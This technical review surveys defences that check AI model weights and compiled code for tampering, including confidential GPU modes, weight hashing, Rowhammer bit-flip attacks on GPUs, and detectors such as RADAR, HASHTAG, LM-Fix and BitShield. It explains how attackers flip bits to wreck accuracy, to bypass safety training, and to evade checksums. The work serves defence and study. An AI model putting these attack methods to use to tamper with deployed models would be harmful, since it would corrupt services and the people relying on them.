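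The owner can link the weights to the report in a similar way. The launch image contains a loader and the owner's public key. The loader verifies the signed manifest and hashes the weights before sending them to the GPU. If an intruder removes this check from the loader, the image's digest changes and the owner withholds the key. If the owner never added the check, attestation will succeed with any weights.

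The kernels travel from the virtual machine to the GPU through memory that the host can read and write. Gu and colleagues couldn't observe how the system protects them, because that part of NVIDIA's software is closed. They infer that the driver encrypts the kernels and that the GPU authenticates them on arrival. If so, the GPU receives the kernels the virtual machine sent, but nothing in this exchange compares them with an approved version. Kernels compiled just in time would pass the same authentication.

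They also found weaknesses in the channels they could inspect. The driver encrypts the content of its management commands to the GPU but leaves most of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable and writable. An attacker on the host could use this to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which they call a partial loss of integrity. They didn't demonstrate a change to a model's output.

After loading, the weights are stored unencrypted in a protected region of GPU memory, and a firewall blocks the host from reaching it. Gu and colleagues tested the related firewall around the GPU's control registers by reading all 4.2 million fields. About 99.8% returned zero and most of the rest returned errors, but 1,042 returned other values, and no public documentation explains what most of those fields do. The threat model excludes physical attacks on memory inside the GPU's package.

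Jobs that span several GPUs have had the same gap as ITX. Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted to keep it fast. The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt this traffic.

### What NVIDIA's confidential mode costs

Published overheads for NVIDIA's confidential mode range from 1% to 40%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains much of the range. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same language models with and without protection on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. When serving models, well-tuned systems lost about 1 to 3% of their throughput, while standard serving software lost 30 to 40%. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%.

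The GPU's arithmetic was about as fast as before. The delays came from three kinds of communication:

- Launching a kernel took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, because the command passes through an encrypted control channel.
- Copies between the main processor and a GPU ran at about 10 gigabytes per second, since only one processor core at a time encrypts data for each GPU. At that rate, moving a 100-gigabyte model takes about 10 seconds.
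- Traffic between GPUs also needs encryption, which accounts for the overhead in training.

Launch overhead explains why tuning helps so much. In a synthetic test, one step of text generation required about 181 launches. The step took 2,644 microseconds without protection and 6,358 with it. Asad and Grunseid then used a CUDA graph, which records the sequence of kernels so that the host can submit them all at once. This cut the protected step to 2,589 microseconds, 4% slower than the unprotected version. At 12 extra microseconds each, the 181 launches account for only about 2,200 of the 3,700 microseconds that protection first added, so 12 microseconds per launch is probably a minimum.

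A CUDA graph looks a little like the IPU's fixed schedule, but the host builds the graph and NVIDIA's signed report contains no digest of it.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses on a single H100 rented from Google. At a fixed rate of requests, throughput fell by 15% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower, protected speed. The wait for the first word of an answer rose by 22% and 28%, respectively. Wang and colleagues did not profile the causes, so their results can't show how much of the loss tuning would recover. They ran the tests with the virtual machine's Secure Boot turned off and do not claim that the configuration was fully secure.

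These overheads come from isolation and encryption while the model runs, and comparing digests does not add to them. Asad and Grunseid did not time the steps that belong to the load-time check, which are attestation and starting the virtual machine.

### Hashing the weights after they reach the GPU

A loader in the virtual machine hashes the weights before they are copied to the GPU. Sentry, the system by Gan and Ghodsi, instead hashes the copy in GPU memory. This detects changes made during the transfer, and it also works when data goes from storage to the GPU without passing through the main processor.

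Ordinary SHA-256 is poorly suited to a GPU because it processes blocks in sequence, while a GPU is fast only when thousands of threads work at once. Sentry therefore offers two constructions that divide the work. One is a Merkle tree, in which each thread hashes one 8,192-byte block of weights. Other threads then hash neighbouring digests together in pairs until a single digest remains. The largest model in the tests, GPT2-XL, has about a million blocks and needs about 20 rounds of pairing. A change to any weight changes its block's digest and every digest above it, including the final one.

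A lattice hash adds the block digests instead of pairing them. If M₁ to Mₖ are the blocks and h is an ordinary hash function, the digest is

D = h(1, M₁) + h(2, M₂) + … + h(k, Mₖ).

Each h is a list of thirty-two 16-bit numbers. The GPU adds the lists position by position, modulo 2^16. Including each block's number prevents an attacker from swapping blocks unnoticed. Since the order of addition doesn't matter, Sentry can add the digests of small layers to the total while still hashing large ones. After fine-tuning, an owner can subtract the old digests of the changed blocks and add the new ones.

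Addition also gives an attacker more freedom than a Merkle tree does, because changes to several blocks can cancel out, as they did in the toy checksum. A long enough digest prevents anyone from finding such a combination. Sentry's 64-byte digest seems short for a sum over a million blocks, so the tree looks like the safer choice against deliberate tampering.

Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with two image classifiers (ResNet152 and VGG19) and three language models (BERT, GPT2 and GPT2-XL), which had between 60 million and 1.6 billion weights. The fastest Merkle version was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the main processor, with the highest figure for GPT2-XL using the hash function SHA-3. With SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions to accelerate, all the Merkle versions were between 1.1 and 30 times as fast. The baseline hashed each model as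 one sequential stream on a 64-core processor, so part of the gain comes from the Merkle tree, which a processor could use too.

The three versions differ in how they deal with layers that lie scattered around GPU memory:

| Version | How it reads the layers | Extra memory for GPT2-XL (8,623 MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Coalesced | copies them into one continuous area first | 8,623 MB |
| Per-layer | hashes each layer separately, then combines the digests | 54 MB |
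| In-place | uses a table of addresses to hash them where they are | 54 MB |

In-place hashing was usually the fastest. Coalesced hashing needs room for a second copy of the model, so it won't work on a GPU whose memory is nearly full. Per-layer hashing was usually the slowest, especially for ResNet152, which has 932 layers, but it shows which layer changed.

Four types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical digests, so one reference digest can be used across a mixed fleet if the weights have the same format on each GPU. The direct path from storage to GPU was tested only in a compatibility mode that passes data through the main processor's memory, so it was not tested at full speed.

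Sentry's threat model covers tampering only until the neural network is in GPU memory, so Sentry misses any later change unless the user repeats the check. The threat model also excludes a hostile host, which could replace the hashing kernels with code that returns the expected digest. Gan and Ghodsi suggest running Sentry inside a confidential virtual machine, which would address the hostile host problem, but they did not build this.

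### When loading changes the weights

Like a compiler, loading software may change the bytes of the weights. It may quantize them, rearrange them to suit the chip or shard them, which means dividing them among several chips. Here is the toy network, with its weights stored first as 32-bit numbers and then as 8-bit integers:

| Stage | Bytes, in hexadecimal |
|---|---|
| File on disk | 00 00 A0 40, 00 00 00 40, 00 00 40 40, 00 00 80 40 |
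| After quantization | 05 02 03 04 |
| After rearrangement by sensor | 05 03 02 04 |
| After sharding | 05 03 on chip A, 02 04 on chip B |

The network gives the same answer at every stage. With readings of 3 and 1, chip A contributes 15 to the stop score and 9 to the go score, and chip B contributes 2 and 4, so the totals are still 17 and 13. But the bytes differ at each stage, so a check against the file's digest would report tampering every time an untampered network is loaded.

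Rearranging the weights loses no information, so the measurer can still read them in their original order and the owner doesn't need a new reference. Sentry's in-place version does this for scattered layers by following the model's own list of them. Quantization, however, loses information by rounding the weights. A 4 in memory could have been 4.1 or 3.8 in the file, so the measurer can't reconstruct the original bytes and the owner has to make a second reference.

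To make reference digests, the owner verifies the signed file on a trusted machine and loads it with the same software, settings and number of chips as in deployment. The owner then reads the weights back from each chip in a fixed order and hashes them, together with each layer's name, shape and number format. The resulting digests go into a signed manifest along with the file's digest and the version of the loading software. In deployment, the measurer hashes the same items in the same order and compares each chip's digest with that chip's entry in the manifest.

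The second reference has to include the scale factors that quantization produces. Most weights aren't whole numbers, so the software stores small integers and a factor to multiply them by. In the toy network the factor is 1. If an attacker doubles it for the go score alone, that score rises from 13 to 26 and the vehicle drives off, even though all four stored weights are unchanged. Leftover bytes in the padding between layers can change the digest from one load to the next. The owner can prevent this by filling the padding with zeros or leaving it out of the hash.

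The method works only if the conversion gives the same bytes every time. Some quantization methods choose their scale factors by running sample inputs, and others round randomly. The owner can save the scale factors and the random seed as further inputs, as with saved autotuning choices. Quantizing once before signing and distributing the quantized file is simpler, because the loader then only has to copy and divide the weights. Either way, someone else should repeat the conversion before the owner signs the second reference.

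Sharding increases the number of references needed. An owner who runs one model in two number formats, on either four or eight chips, needs four manifests with 24 chip entries in all. The lattice hash could reduce this to one reference per number format if each chip receives whole blocks and keeps the original block numbers, because the chips' sums then add up to the digest of the full model, however many chips there are. But a mismatch would no longer show which chip had the altered weights.

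## Rechecking the weights in memory during operation

A load-time check can't detect changes made to the weights afterward. Since 2025, researchers have shown that another user of the same GPU can alter the weights in its memory without special privileges.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU, the NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that some cloud providers rent out. They spent about 30 hours on each of four memory banks and found eight bits they could flip. They assumed that the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU and that its memory error correction (ECC) is off.

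Flipping a single bit reduced the accuracy of five well-known image classifiers, which had ranged from 57% to 80%, to 0.12% or less. The classifiers stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which a few bits, called the exponent, set the number's size. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536. Flips in less important bits changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

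Lin and colleagues moved the victim's data by a random distance before each attempt, so the bit flip landed on a different weight each time. Within eight attempts, the most damaging flip had on average removed more than 99% of a classifier's accuracy, so the attacker didn't need to hit a particular weight.

They found no flips on an A100, which uses a different type of memory (HBM2e), or on an RTX 3080. They also note that NVIDIA's confidential mode gives the whole GPU to one virtual machine, which rules out this kind of sharing.

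### What error-correcting memory prevents

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used bit flips on the same type of card, again with ECC off, to corrupt page tables, the records that determine which memory a program can access. The attacking program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory, and it copied a language model's weights. In another test, it altered one branch in the machine code of NVIDIA's matrix library, which reduced accuracy from as much as 80% to 0%. That test left the weights intact, so their digest would have matched. The program also gained full control of the host, where it could have disabled a weight checker.

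NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main defence. ECC stores a short code beside the data, and the memory controller uses the code to correct one flipped bit or detect two. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6.5% of memory, and in the *GPUHammer* tests it slowed machine-learning workloads by 3 to 10%.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, tested this defence with a much stronger attack. With ECC off, they flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the first attack. They could turn ECC on only for the A6000. Hammering four banks on that GPU produced 57,247 flips with ECC off. With ECC on, hammering four banks produced 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct, typically two flips close together. It also produced one triple flip, which the hardware treated as a single flip, changing a fourth bit to "correct"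 it and continuing without an alarm.

ECC neutralised nearly all the flips, but the rest were still dangerous. Each uncorrectable error stopped all work on the GPU until a reset, and these errors occurred about once an hour, often enough for an attacker to disrupt a service badly. Lin and colleagues also used both kinds of error to take control of the host. They didn't alter a model's weights with ECC on, though an attacker with that much access could. They found no flips on the GPUs they tested that had HBM or GDDR6X memory, or on the newer ones with GDDR6.

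A stronger code would not help against an intruder who can change weights through ordinary memory writes. When software writes a new weight, the memory controller computes a new code for it, so the two match. Detecting the change requires a reference from before the intrusion.

### RADAR: a two-bit signature for each group of weights

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) checks for one particular attack, which uses the network's gradients to find the bits that do the most damage when flipped. Ten such flips reduce the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 from about 70% to 0.18%, whereas 100 random flips reduce it by less than 1%. RADAR concentrates on the top bit of the 8-bit weights because the attack usually flips that bit. It did so for 91% of its flips on ResNet-18 and for all of them on the smaller ResNet-20.

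It processes each layer in six steps:

1. It sorts the weights into groups whose members are far apart in memory, for example every eighth weight. This is called interleaving, and it makes two flips less likely to fall in the same group.
2. A secret 16-bit key determines whether to add or subtract each weight.
3. It adds up the group with these signs to get a sum, M.
4. It reduces M to a two-bit signature. The first bit is ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and the second is ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.
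5. It computes reference signatures before deployment and keeps them in memory on the chip, which the paper assumes the attacker can't reach. In service, it computes each signature again when the weights arrive from DRAM and compares the two.
6. If they differ, it sets every weight in the group to zero.

The top bit of an 8-bit weight is worth 128, so flipping it changes M by 128, which always changes the second signature bit. Suppose the toy network's four weights form one group and the key gives the signs +, −, +, −. The approved sum is then 5 − 2 + 3 − 4 = 2.

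| Weights in memory | Change | M | Signature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 3, 4 | none | 2 | 00 | matches |
| −123, 2, 3, 4 | one top bit | −126 | 11 | detected |
| −123, 2, −125, 4 | two top bits, both added | −254 | 10 | detected |
| −123, −126, 3, 4 | two top bits, one added and one subtracted | 2 | 00 | missed |
| 4, 2, 4, 4 | two small changes | 2 | 00 | missed |

In the fourth row, the two changes cancel because the key adds one weight and subtracts the other. At readings of 3 and 1, the stop score falls to −495, so the vehicle drives off. An attacker who doesn't know the key but gets two top-bit flips into one group has about an even chance of choosing a pair that cancels. Interleaving makes it harder to get both flips into one group.

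The last row shows the tampering from the first section. It would go undetected even if the sum changed slightly, since any M from 0 to 127 gives the signature 00.

Li and colleagues report that RADAR detected about 96% of the flips on ResNet-18. Setting the affected groups to zero raised accuracy from 0.18% to 61% with groups of 512 weights, and to 66% with groups of 128. This works because most weights in a large network are close to zero. In the toy network, setting the group to zero would leave both scores at zero.

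The evaluation also covered attackers who know about the checksum but not its secrets. Adding ten flips to cancel out the first ten did little to evade the interleaved checksum. Attackers who flipped the second-highest bit instead of the top bit needed about 30 flips rather than 10 to do similar damage to ResNet-20, and a third signature bit can detect those flips.

### HASHTAG: one byte for each of a few layers

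*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) defends against the same attack by hashing only the layers that the attack is likely to target. To find these layers, it estimates how much the network's error L would change if a weight w changed sign, using the score (w × ∂L/∂w)². A layer's sensitivity is the average of its five highest scores, and the most sensitive layers become the "checkpoint layers" that are hashed.

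Each checkpoint layer gets a Pearson hash, which needs a table T containing the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. The hash starts at 0. For each weight x, the program combines x with the current hash h by XOR, which gives a 1 wherever their bits differ, and looks up the result in the table:

h ← T[h XOR x]

With the toy weights, the first lookup is T[0 XOR 5] = T[5]. If that entry is 200, the next lookup is T[200 XOR 2] = T[202], and so on. The final h is a one-byte digest. The owner reads the weights in a secret order and stores the digest and its table on the chip, which takes 257 bytes per layer.

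This hash always detects a change to a single weight. T never gives the same output for two different inputs, so once the hash differs from its approved value, it stays different at least until another altered weight is processed. If several weights have changed, the last of them can return the hash to its approved value, but only one of that weight's 256 possible values does so. An attacker who can't calculate that value therefore has a 1 in 256 chance of escaping detection.

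If the attack changes several weights in each of l checkpoint layers, the chance that every hash still matches is (1/256)^l. The detection rate is therefore at least 1 − (1/256)^l, although the paper mistakenly gives the chance of a miss, (1/256)^l, as the lower bound on detection. With two such layers, about one attack in 65,000 would go undetected. The bound depends on keeping the order secret, because an attacker who knew both the order and the table could calculate the one value that restores the hash.

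Using between one and five checkpoint layers, HASHTAG detected all 50 attacks on each of six image classifiers and raised no false alarms. Fifty detections in a row are still consistent with a true detection rate of about 94%.

### Comparing the published figures

Javaheripi and Koushanfar also ran a version with more checkpoint layers so that they could compare the share of individual flips detected:

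| Model | System | Layers checked | Flips detected | Storage | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | RADAR | all 20 | 97.5% | 8.2 KB | 5.27% |
| ResNet-20 | HASHTAG | 8 of 20 | 100% | 2.1 KB | 0.03% |
| ResNet-18 | RADAR | all 21 | 96.2% | 5.6 KB | 1.83% |
| ResNet-18 | HASHTAG | 7 of 21 | 100% | 1.8 KB | 0.01% |

RADAR's abstract gives an overhead below 1%, but that is for ResNet-18 without interleaving.

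HASHTAG appears to be faster than RADAR, but the paper's figure of about 180 times as fast is misleading. RADAR's times come from a simulated Arm Cortex-M4F, while HASHTAG ran on a real Arm Cortex-A57. ResNet-18 took 3.3 seconds in the simulation and 20.9 seconds on the A57, so HASHTAG's percentage overheads look small partly because the network itself ran so slowly. On the same board's GPU, ResNet-18 took 0.2 seconds, so the 0.7 milliseconds needed to check two layers would add about 0.35%.

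Checking only five of MobileNetV2's 53 layers reduces overhead in large part because the program doesn't read the other 48. An attacker can therefore flip any number of bits in those 48 layers without causing a hash mismatch. Under the threat model, the attacker may know which layers are checked, but the tests used the standard attack, which isn't designed to avoid them.

An attacker who avoids the sensitive layers should have to use less damaging bit flips, and probably more of them. With floating-point weights, this may not be much of an obstacle. Lin and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which flipping a single bit in any one of almost half of a network's weights could badly damage its accuracy, and their own attack succeeded at random positions. Hashing every layer leaves no unchecked layers to attack. Choosing different layers at random for each check at least prevents the attacker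 from knowing which ones are unchecked, though detection then takes longer.

### Weight checks for large language models

RADAR and HASHTAG are early results on vision models with at most tens of millions of weights, but some of their properties hold at any model size. A Pearson hash also detects any single changed byte in a language model, and its storage depends on the number of layers, not their size.

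The detection rates don't carry over to other settings, because they depend on which bits one attack flips in 8-bit image classifiers. RADAR's signature, if computed over the raw bytes, would miss many of the flips that ruined the classifiers in *GPUHammer*. The top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight is the second-highest bit of its byte, so flipping it changes the sum by 64 instead of 128, and the two-bit signature changes only about half the time. The signature's optional third bit would catch these flips.

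The time overheads are also a poor guide. A language model rereads its weights from memory for each new piece of text it generates, and this usually limits its speed. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of how errors spread through language models, warns that checksums add memory accesses and that engineers would have to build them into many GPU kernels. It proposes protecting only some matrix multiplications, but it estimates the overhead by counting arithmetic operations, which leaves out the extra memory traffic.

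*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) tests the model's behaviour instead of hashing its weights. After the model generates an answer, it processes a fixed test text, and the system compares its final layer's output with a copy saved at deployment. The user receives the answer only if the two match. The saved copy takes up less than a kilobyte, and the test can also reveal faults in the chip's caches or arithmetic.

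The researchers flipped 500,000 random bits, one at a time, in each of ten language models with 1 to 30 billion weights, running on an NVIDIA A100. With a test text of 200 tokens (words or parts of words), the check detected between 91.1% and 99.8% of the flips and added about 1 to 8% to the running time. The paper's abstract gives the detection rate as more than 94%, but the rate was lower for five of the ten models. Most of the missed flips were in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the models predicted text. The added time was measured for answers of up to 200 tokens, so it would be proportionally larger for a service that gives shorter answers.

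LM-Fix also detected every tested version of two attacks that bypass a model's safety training with 5 to 25 flips, but neither attack was designed to evade the check. A fixed text uses only some of the weights, so an attacker could change the numbers that represent a word missing from the text, and the output might stay the same. A larger share of the weights would go unchecked in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.

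A hash of all the weights doesn't have this gap, and it also detects changes that leave the weights looking normal. *SBFA* (2025) describes an attack in which flipping a single bit brings a language model close to random guessing, although the altered weight stays within the normal range for its layer. A check for abnormal values would miss this change, but a hash would detect it.

*SANAI* (2026) focuses on repairing weights. It hides error-correcting codes inside them and uses a secret key to spread each code's weights around the model. With 8% of the bits flipped at random, three protected models with 7 to 13 billion weights predicted text as well as before, while unprotected models failed at every error rate tested. Accuracy on question-answering tests was less robust in two of the three protected models. Hiding the codes changes the weights slightly, so the owner has to compute the reference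 digest afterwards.

### Legitimate changes to the weights

Operators also change weights on purpose while a model is in service, commonly by applying an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a large model for one customer or task. If an adapter adds −1, 0, 1 and 0 to the toy network's weights, they become 4, 2, 4 and 4, the same bytes that the attacker produced earlier. No hash function can distinguish the two cases, so the comparer needs a record of which change the owner authorised.

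Rechecking a model that uses adapters is easiest if each adapter stays separate from the base weights. The GPU computes with the base weights and then adds the adapter's contribution, so the base model's reference remains valid and each adapter has a small reference of its own. An owner with 20 adapters needs 21 references. If the serving software merges the adapters into the base weights, each merged version needs new references for every layer that changed. Allowing any two of the 20 adapters to be merged at once would add 190 more versions.

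Merging also makes an adapter harder to remove. Because of rounding, subtracting it later may not restore the original bytes, so the software should reload the affected layers from a verified copy.

The owner should compute the new references on a trusted machine before the swap, because references computed from the serving machine's memory afterward would match any weights that had already been tampered with. The owner should then sign the references together with a version number, which stops an intruder from bringing back an old adapter. The serving machine verifies the signature, pauses the check on the affected layers, makes the swap, switches to the new references and immediately checks the result.

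The same rules apply to LM-Fix's test output, which is valid for only one set of weights, and to RADAR's recovery. After RADAR sets a group of weights to zero, a full hash of that layer will not match the expected value until somebody reloads the weights.

### Activations and the attention cache

A language model also depends on data that it produces as it runs. Activations are the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. The attention cache, also called the KV cache, holds results from earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. Both depend on the user's input, so the owner can't compute reference digests for them at compile time.

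Altering data other than the weights, such as the attention cache, can change a model's answer even when every weight matches its reference. *CacheTrap* (2025) reports using Rowhammer to flip one chosen bit in the attention cache of a GPU running LLaMA-3.1-8B.

The usual remedy is to compute a reference value when the chip writes the data and check against that value when the chip reads the data back. This check doesn't catch data that was already wrong when the chip wrote it.

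*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) applies this to vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. vLLM can share blocks of the cache between requests, so one flipped bit may affect several users. The proposed patch checks a block's checksum on the host when vLLM schedules a request that will use the block. The patch can still miss a flip that happens just after this check or before the system records the block's first checksum.

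The reported slowdown is a minimum, because the tests handled one request at a time on a computer whose processor and GPU share their memory. With a separate GPU, the host would have to fetch about 2.25 megabytes for every block it checks. When the GPU recomputes a block after a mismatch, it may add numbers in a different order, so the replacement can differ slightly from the original even without any fault.

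vLLM's maintainers declined the patch because they didn't consider the attack plausible in current deployments. That seems reasonable for GPUs with HBM, given the negative Rowhammer results so far, but less so for shared workstation cards with GDDR6.

Activations change too quickly for the host to check them one by one. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a circuit between the accelerator and its memory. The circuit adds a keyed check, similar to a MAC, to activations and cache data when the accelerator writes them to memory, and verifies the check when the accelerator reads them back. It also keeps records on the chip to prevent an attacker from substituting an older version of the data.

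The design stores most of the check in the data. It limits 8-bit values to the range −127 to 127, which leaves the code for −128 free as a second way of writing zero. Each zero can then carry one bit of the check, depending on which code the circuit uses. A block with enough zeros holds a 32-bit check without any change to its values. If a block has too few zeros, the circuit overwrites the lowest bit of some other values.

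SILK protects weights in a similar way, by adjusting their lowest bits before deployment. In hardware simulations, reading all the weights of the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B took 0.41% longer with SILK and 1.95% longer with a design that stores separate MACs. Each device has its own key, so the same model has different bytes on every device. An owner who also wants to hash the stored weights therefore needs a separate reference digest for each device.

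## Rechecking the machine code during operation

A network with intact weights can still give wrong answers if somebody changes the instructions that use them. Suppose an attacker leaves the toy network's weights at 5, 2, 3 and 4 but flips one bit in the code that computes the scores, so that it returns before multiplying anything. Both scores then stay at zero whatever the sensors read. If the program chooses "go" when the scores tie, the vehicle never stops, even though every digest of the weights still matches its reference.

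### How often one flipped bit ruins a compiled network

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, made the first systematic study of bit flips in the code of compiled neural networks. They compiled networks into 16 executables, 14 with TVM and two with Meta's Glow compiler. They flipped the bits of the code one at a time and ran the network after each flip. They called a bit vulnerable if flipping it reduced an image classifier to random guessing without crashing the program. In the classifiers, between 0.52% and 3.14% of the code bits were vulnerable. In the one image generator they tested, 7.54% of the bits badly distorted its pictures when flipped.

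*BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar scan of 13 executables compiled with TVM from the classifiers ResNet50, GoogLeNet and DenseNet121. On average, 2.88% of the code bits could each reduce accuracy to chance if flipped. Each executable had between 11,588 and 45,369 such bits, spread throughout the code. About 80% of them, when flipped, also made the network give the same answer to most inputs. The two studies have the same lead author and identical figures for three quantized networks, so the second isn't fully independent confirmation of the first.

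One of their examples works much like the flip in the toy network. An instruction that copies a number between two registers takes two bytes on an x86 processor. Flipping one bit in the first byte turns the two bytes into separate instructions that together return from the function. The processor then skips the rest of the layer, and the layer's output may remain all zeros. In another example, from the 2023 study, a flip corrupts the calculation of where each thread writes its results, so all the threads write to the same place.

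Quantization gives little protection against bit flips in the machine code. It limits how much a flip can change a weight, but the network still depends on correct code. The quantized networks had a smaller share of vulnerable bits than the others but more code, so each still had more than 11,000 vulnerable bits.

An attacker doesn't need to know the weights either, because networks with the same structure compile to similar code. In the 2023 study, Chen and colleagues trained networks with the victim's structure on ten sets of random noise and looked for bits that were vulnerable in every network. About 70% of those bits were also vulnerable in the victim, compared with 2% of bits chosen at random. They then used Rowhammer to attack nine executables five times each on a computer with an Intel i7-8700 processor and DDR4 memory. They needed 1.4 bit flips on average to reduce accuracy to about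 10%, and none of the attacks caused a crash.

Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, point out that attacks on code have to hit an exact bit. They calculate that if one bit per hundred million in memory is flippable, an attacker who has scanned a gigabyte has a 0.26% chance of being able to flip a particular bit. That is a serious obstacle if only one bit will do, but less so if the attacker can use any of thousands of bits in the executable.

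Code in shared libraries seems much less fragile. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in OpenBLAS, a mathematics library for ordinary processors, while running ResNet-50. Only 85 reversals reduced the network's accuracy, and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts, probably because a general library contains a lot of code that any one network never uses. But a harmful flip in a library can affect every network that runs on it, and Yan and colleagues describe an earlier attack, FrameFlip, that needs only one flip.

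### The evidence for GPU code

The researchers ran these scans and attacks on ordinary Intel and AMD processors. In 2023, Chen and colleagues considered it unclear whether GPU memory was vulnerable to bit flips, and in 2025 Lin and colleagues showed that it was. The closest result for GPU code is the *GPUBreach* test in which altering one branch reduced accuracy to zero. Lin and colleagues altered the branch using the write access they had gained, not by flipping a bit in the code.

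So a tiny change to GPU code can be as destructive as one to CPU code. But a single chosen branch doesn't show what share of GPU code bits are vulnerable, and the 2.88% figure may not apply to GPUs. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger et al., 2023) reports that NVIDIA's Volta, Turing and Ampere GPUs use 128 bits for every instruction. A bit flip therefore can't split one instruction into two, as it did in the x86 example, but it could still change a branch or a memory address.

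### A checker in the same memory as the code

A program can compute a digest of its code before each answer and stop if it differs from the digest computed at compile time, but the instructions for this check are also in memory, where an attacker can change them. Changing the branch that follows the comparison can make the program continue after a mismatch. The early return in the x86 example has the same effect because it skips any comparison later in the function.

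An attacker can change the branch that checks the digest instead of matching the digest, so a stronger hash function doesn't help. Using a second checker to protect the first only adds another branch to change. BitShield addresses this problem by making the program's later calculations depend on the checksum, while SAGE moves the comparison off the GPU.

### BitShield: a checksum that works as a key

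BitShield extends TVM to protect both code and weights. After compiling the network, it computes a checksum of the code, c₀. The running program computes the checksum again for each input, giving c*. It uses the two checksums to mask and unmask the operands needed to test the network's decision.

If W is an operand, M is the masking function and M⁻¹ is the unmasking function, then

M⁻¹(c*, M(c₀, W)) = W only when c* = c₀.

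Chen and colleagues use XOR for both functions. Applying XOR twice with the same number restores the original value, while using two different numbers gives a wrong one. Here is an example with a 4-bit checksum instead of BitShield's 32 bits:

| Step | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| Operand W | 0101 | 5 |
| Compile-time checksum c₀ | 1100 | 12 |
| Masked operand | 1001 | 9 |
| Unmasked with c* = 12 (code intact) | 0101 | 5 |
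| Unmasked with c* = 4 (code altered) | 1101 | 13 |

The program doesn't need a branch to check whether the checksums match. If they differ, it continues with 13 instead of 5, and the error should show up in the test result. The compiler also spreads the masking instructions, which contain c₀, throughout the test code, so an attacker who wants to replace c₀ has to change it in many places. Skipping the test also leaves an abnormal result.

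### Testing the decision with gradients

The test measures how the network's last layer would have to change to turn its answer into a random guess. The list y contains the probability that the network gives to each class, and u gives every class the same probability. BitShield measures how far apart y and u are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(u, y). It then computes the gradient of D with respect to the last layer's weights and adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries to get G.

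In the toy network, softmax converts the scores of 17 and 13 into probabilities of about 98% and 2%. Each differs from 0.5 by 0.482. For this network, ignoring signs, the gradient for each weight is that difference multiplied by the weight's sensor reading. With readings of 3 and 1, G = 2 × 0.482 × (3 + 1) = 3.86.

Before deployment, BitShield calculates G for the training data and records the minimum, average and maximum. It then widens the range a little, because real inputs vary more than the training data:

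lower limit = G_min − e(G_avg − G_min)

upper limit = G_max + e(G_max − G_avg)

The main experiments use e = 0.3. If G ranged from 2 to 6 and averaged 4 in the toy network's training data, the limits would be 1.4 and 6.6.

The flip that makes the toy code return early leaves both scores at zero. The network then gives each option a probability of 50%, so G = 0 and the test raises an alarm. But changing the weights to 4, 2, 4 and 4 gives scores of 14 and 16, so G is about 3.05, which is within the limits. The test can therefore miss a wrong answer if the network gives it with ordinary confidence.

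BitShield also puts a direct comparison, called a canary, before every layer. The canary computes the code's checksum and crashes the program if the result doesn't match c₀. An attacker can disable a canary by changing its branch, so canaries are meant to stop simple attacks early, and the masked test is meant to catch attacks that get past them.

### BitShield's results

Chen and colleagues tested BitShield on ten executables of the same three networks, excluding the quantized versions, on an AMD Ryzen Threadripper processor. They simulated Rowhammer on memory modules with between 0.16 and 64.54 vulnerable bits per million. They considered three kinds of attacker, all with full knowledge of the network and the defence. The first flipped the most damaging code bits it could, the second preferred code bits that did less damage, and the third attacked weights. An attack succeeded if it reduced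 accuracy by at least 3% without crashing the program or being detected by BitShield.

Without BitShield, 98.75% of the attacks succeeded. With it, only 2.49% did, which is where the paper's mitigation rate of 97.51% comes from. That rate isn't a detection rate, because it counts every attack that failed for any reason:

| Outcome with BitShield | Attacks on code | Attacks on weights |
|---|---|---|
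| Attacker found no usable bits | 2,346 | 88 |
| Gradient test raised an alarm | 1,254 | 2,225 |
| Canary stopped the program | 1,257 | 0 |
| Attack did too little damage | 143 | 0 |
| Attack succeeded | 0 | 187 |
| Total | 5,000 | 2,500 |

BitShield detected 63% of all the attacks. About a third of the attacks failed because the attacker found no usable bits or the flips did too little damage, and BitShield detected 96% of the rest. It also contributed to the failures, since an attacker who knows about the defence has fewer bits to choose from.

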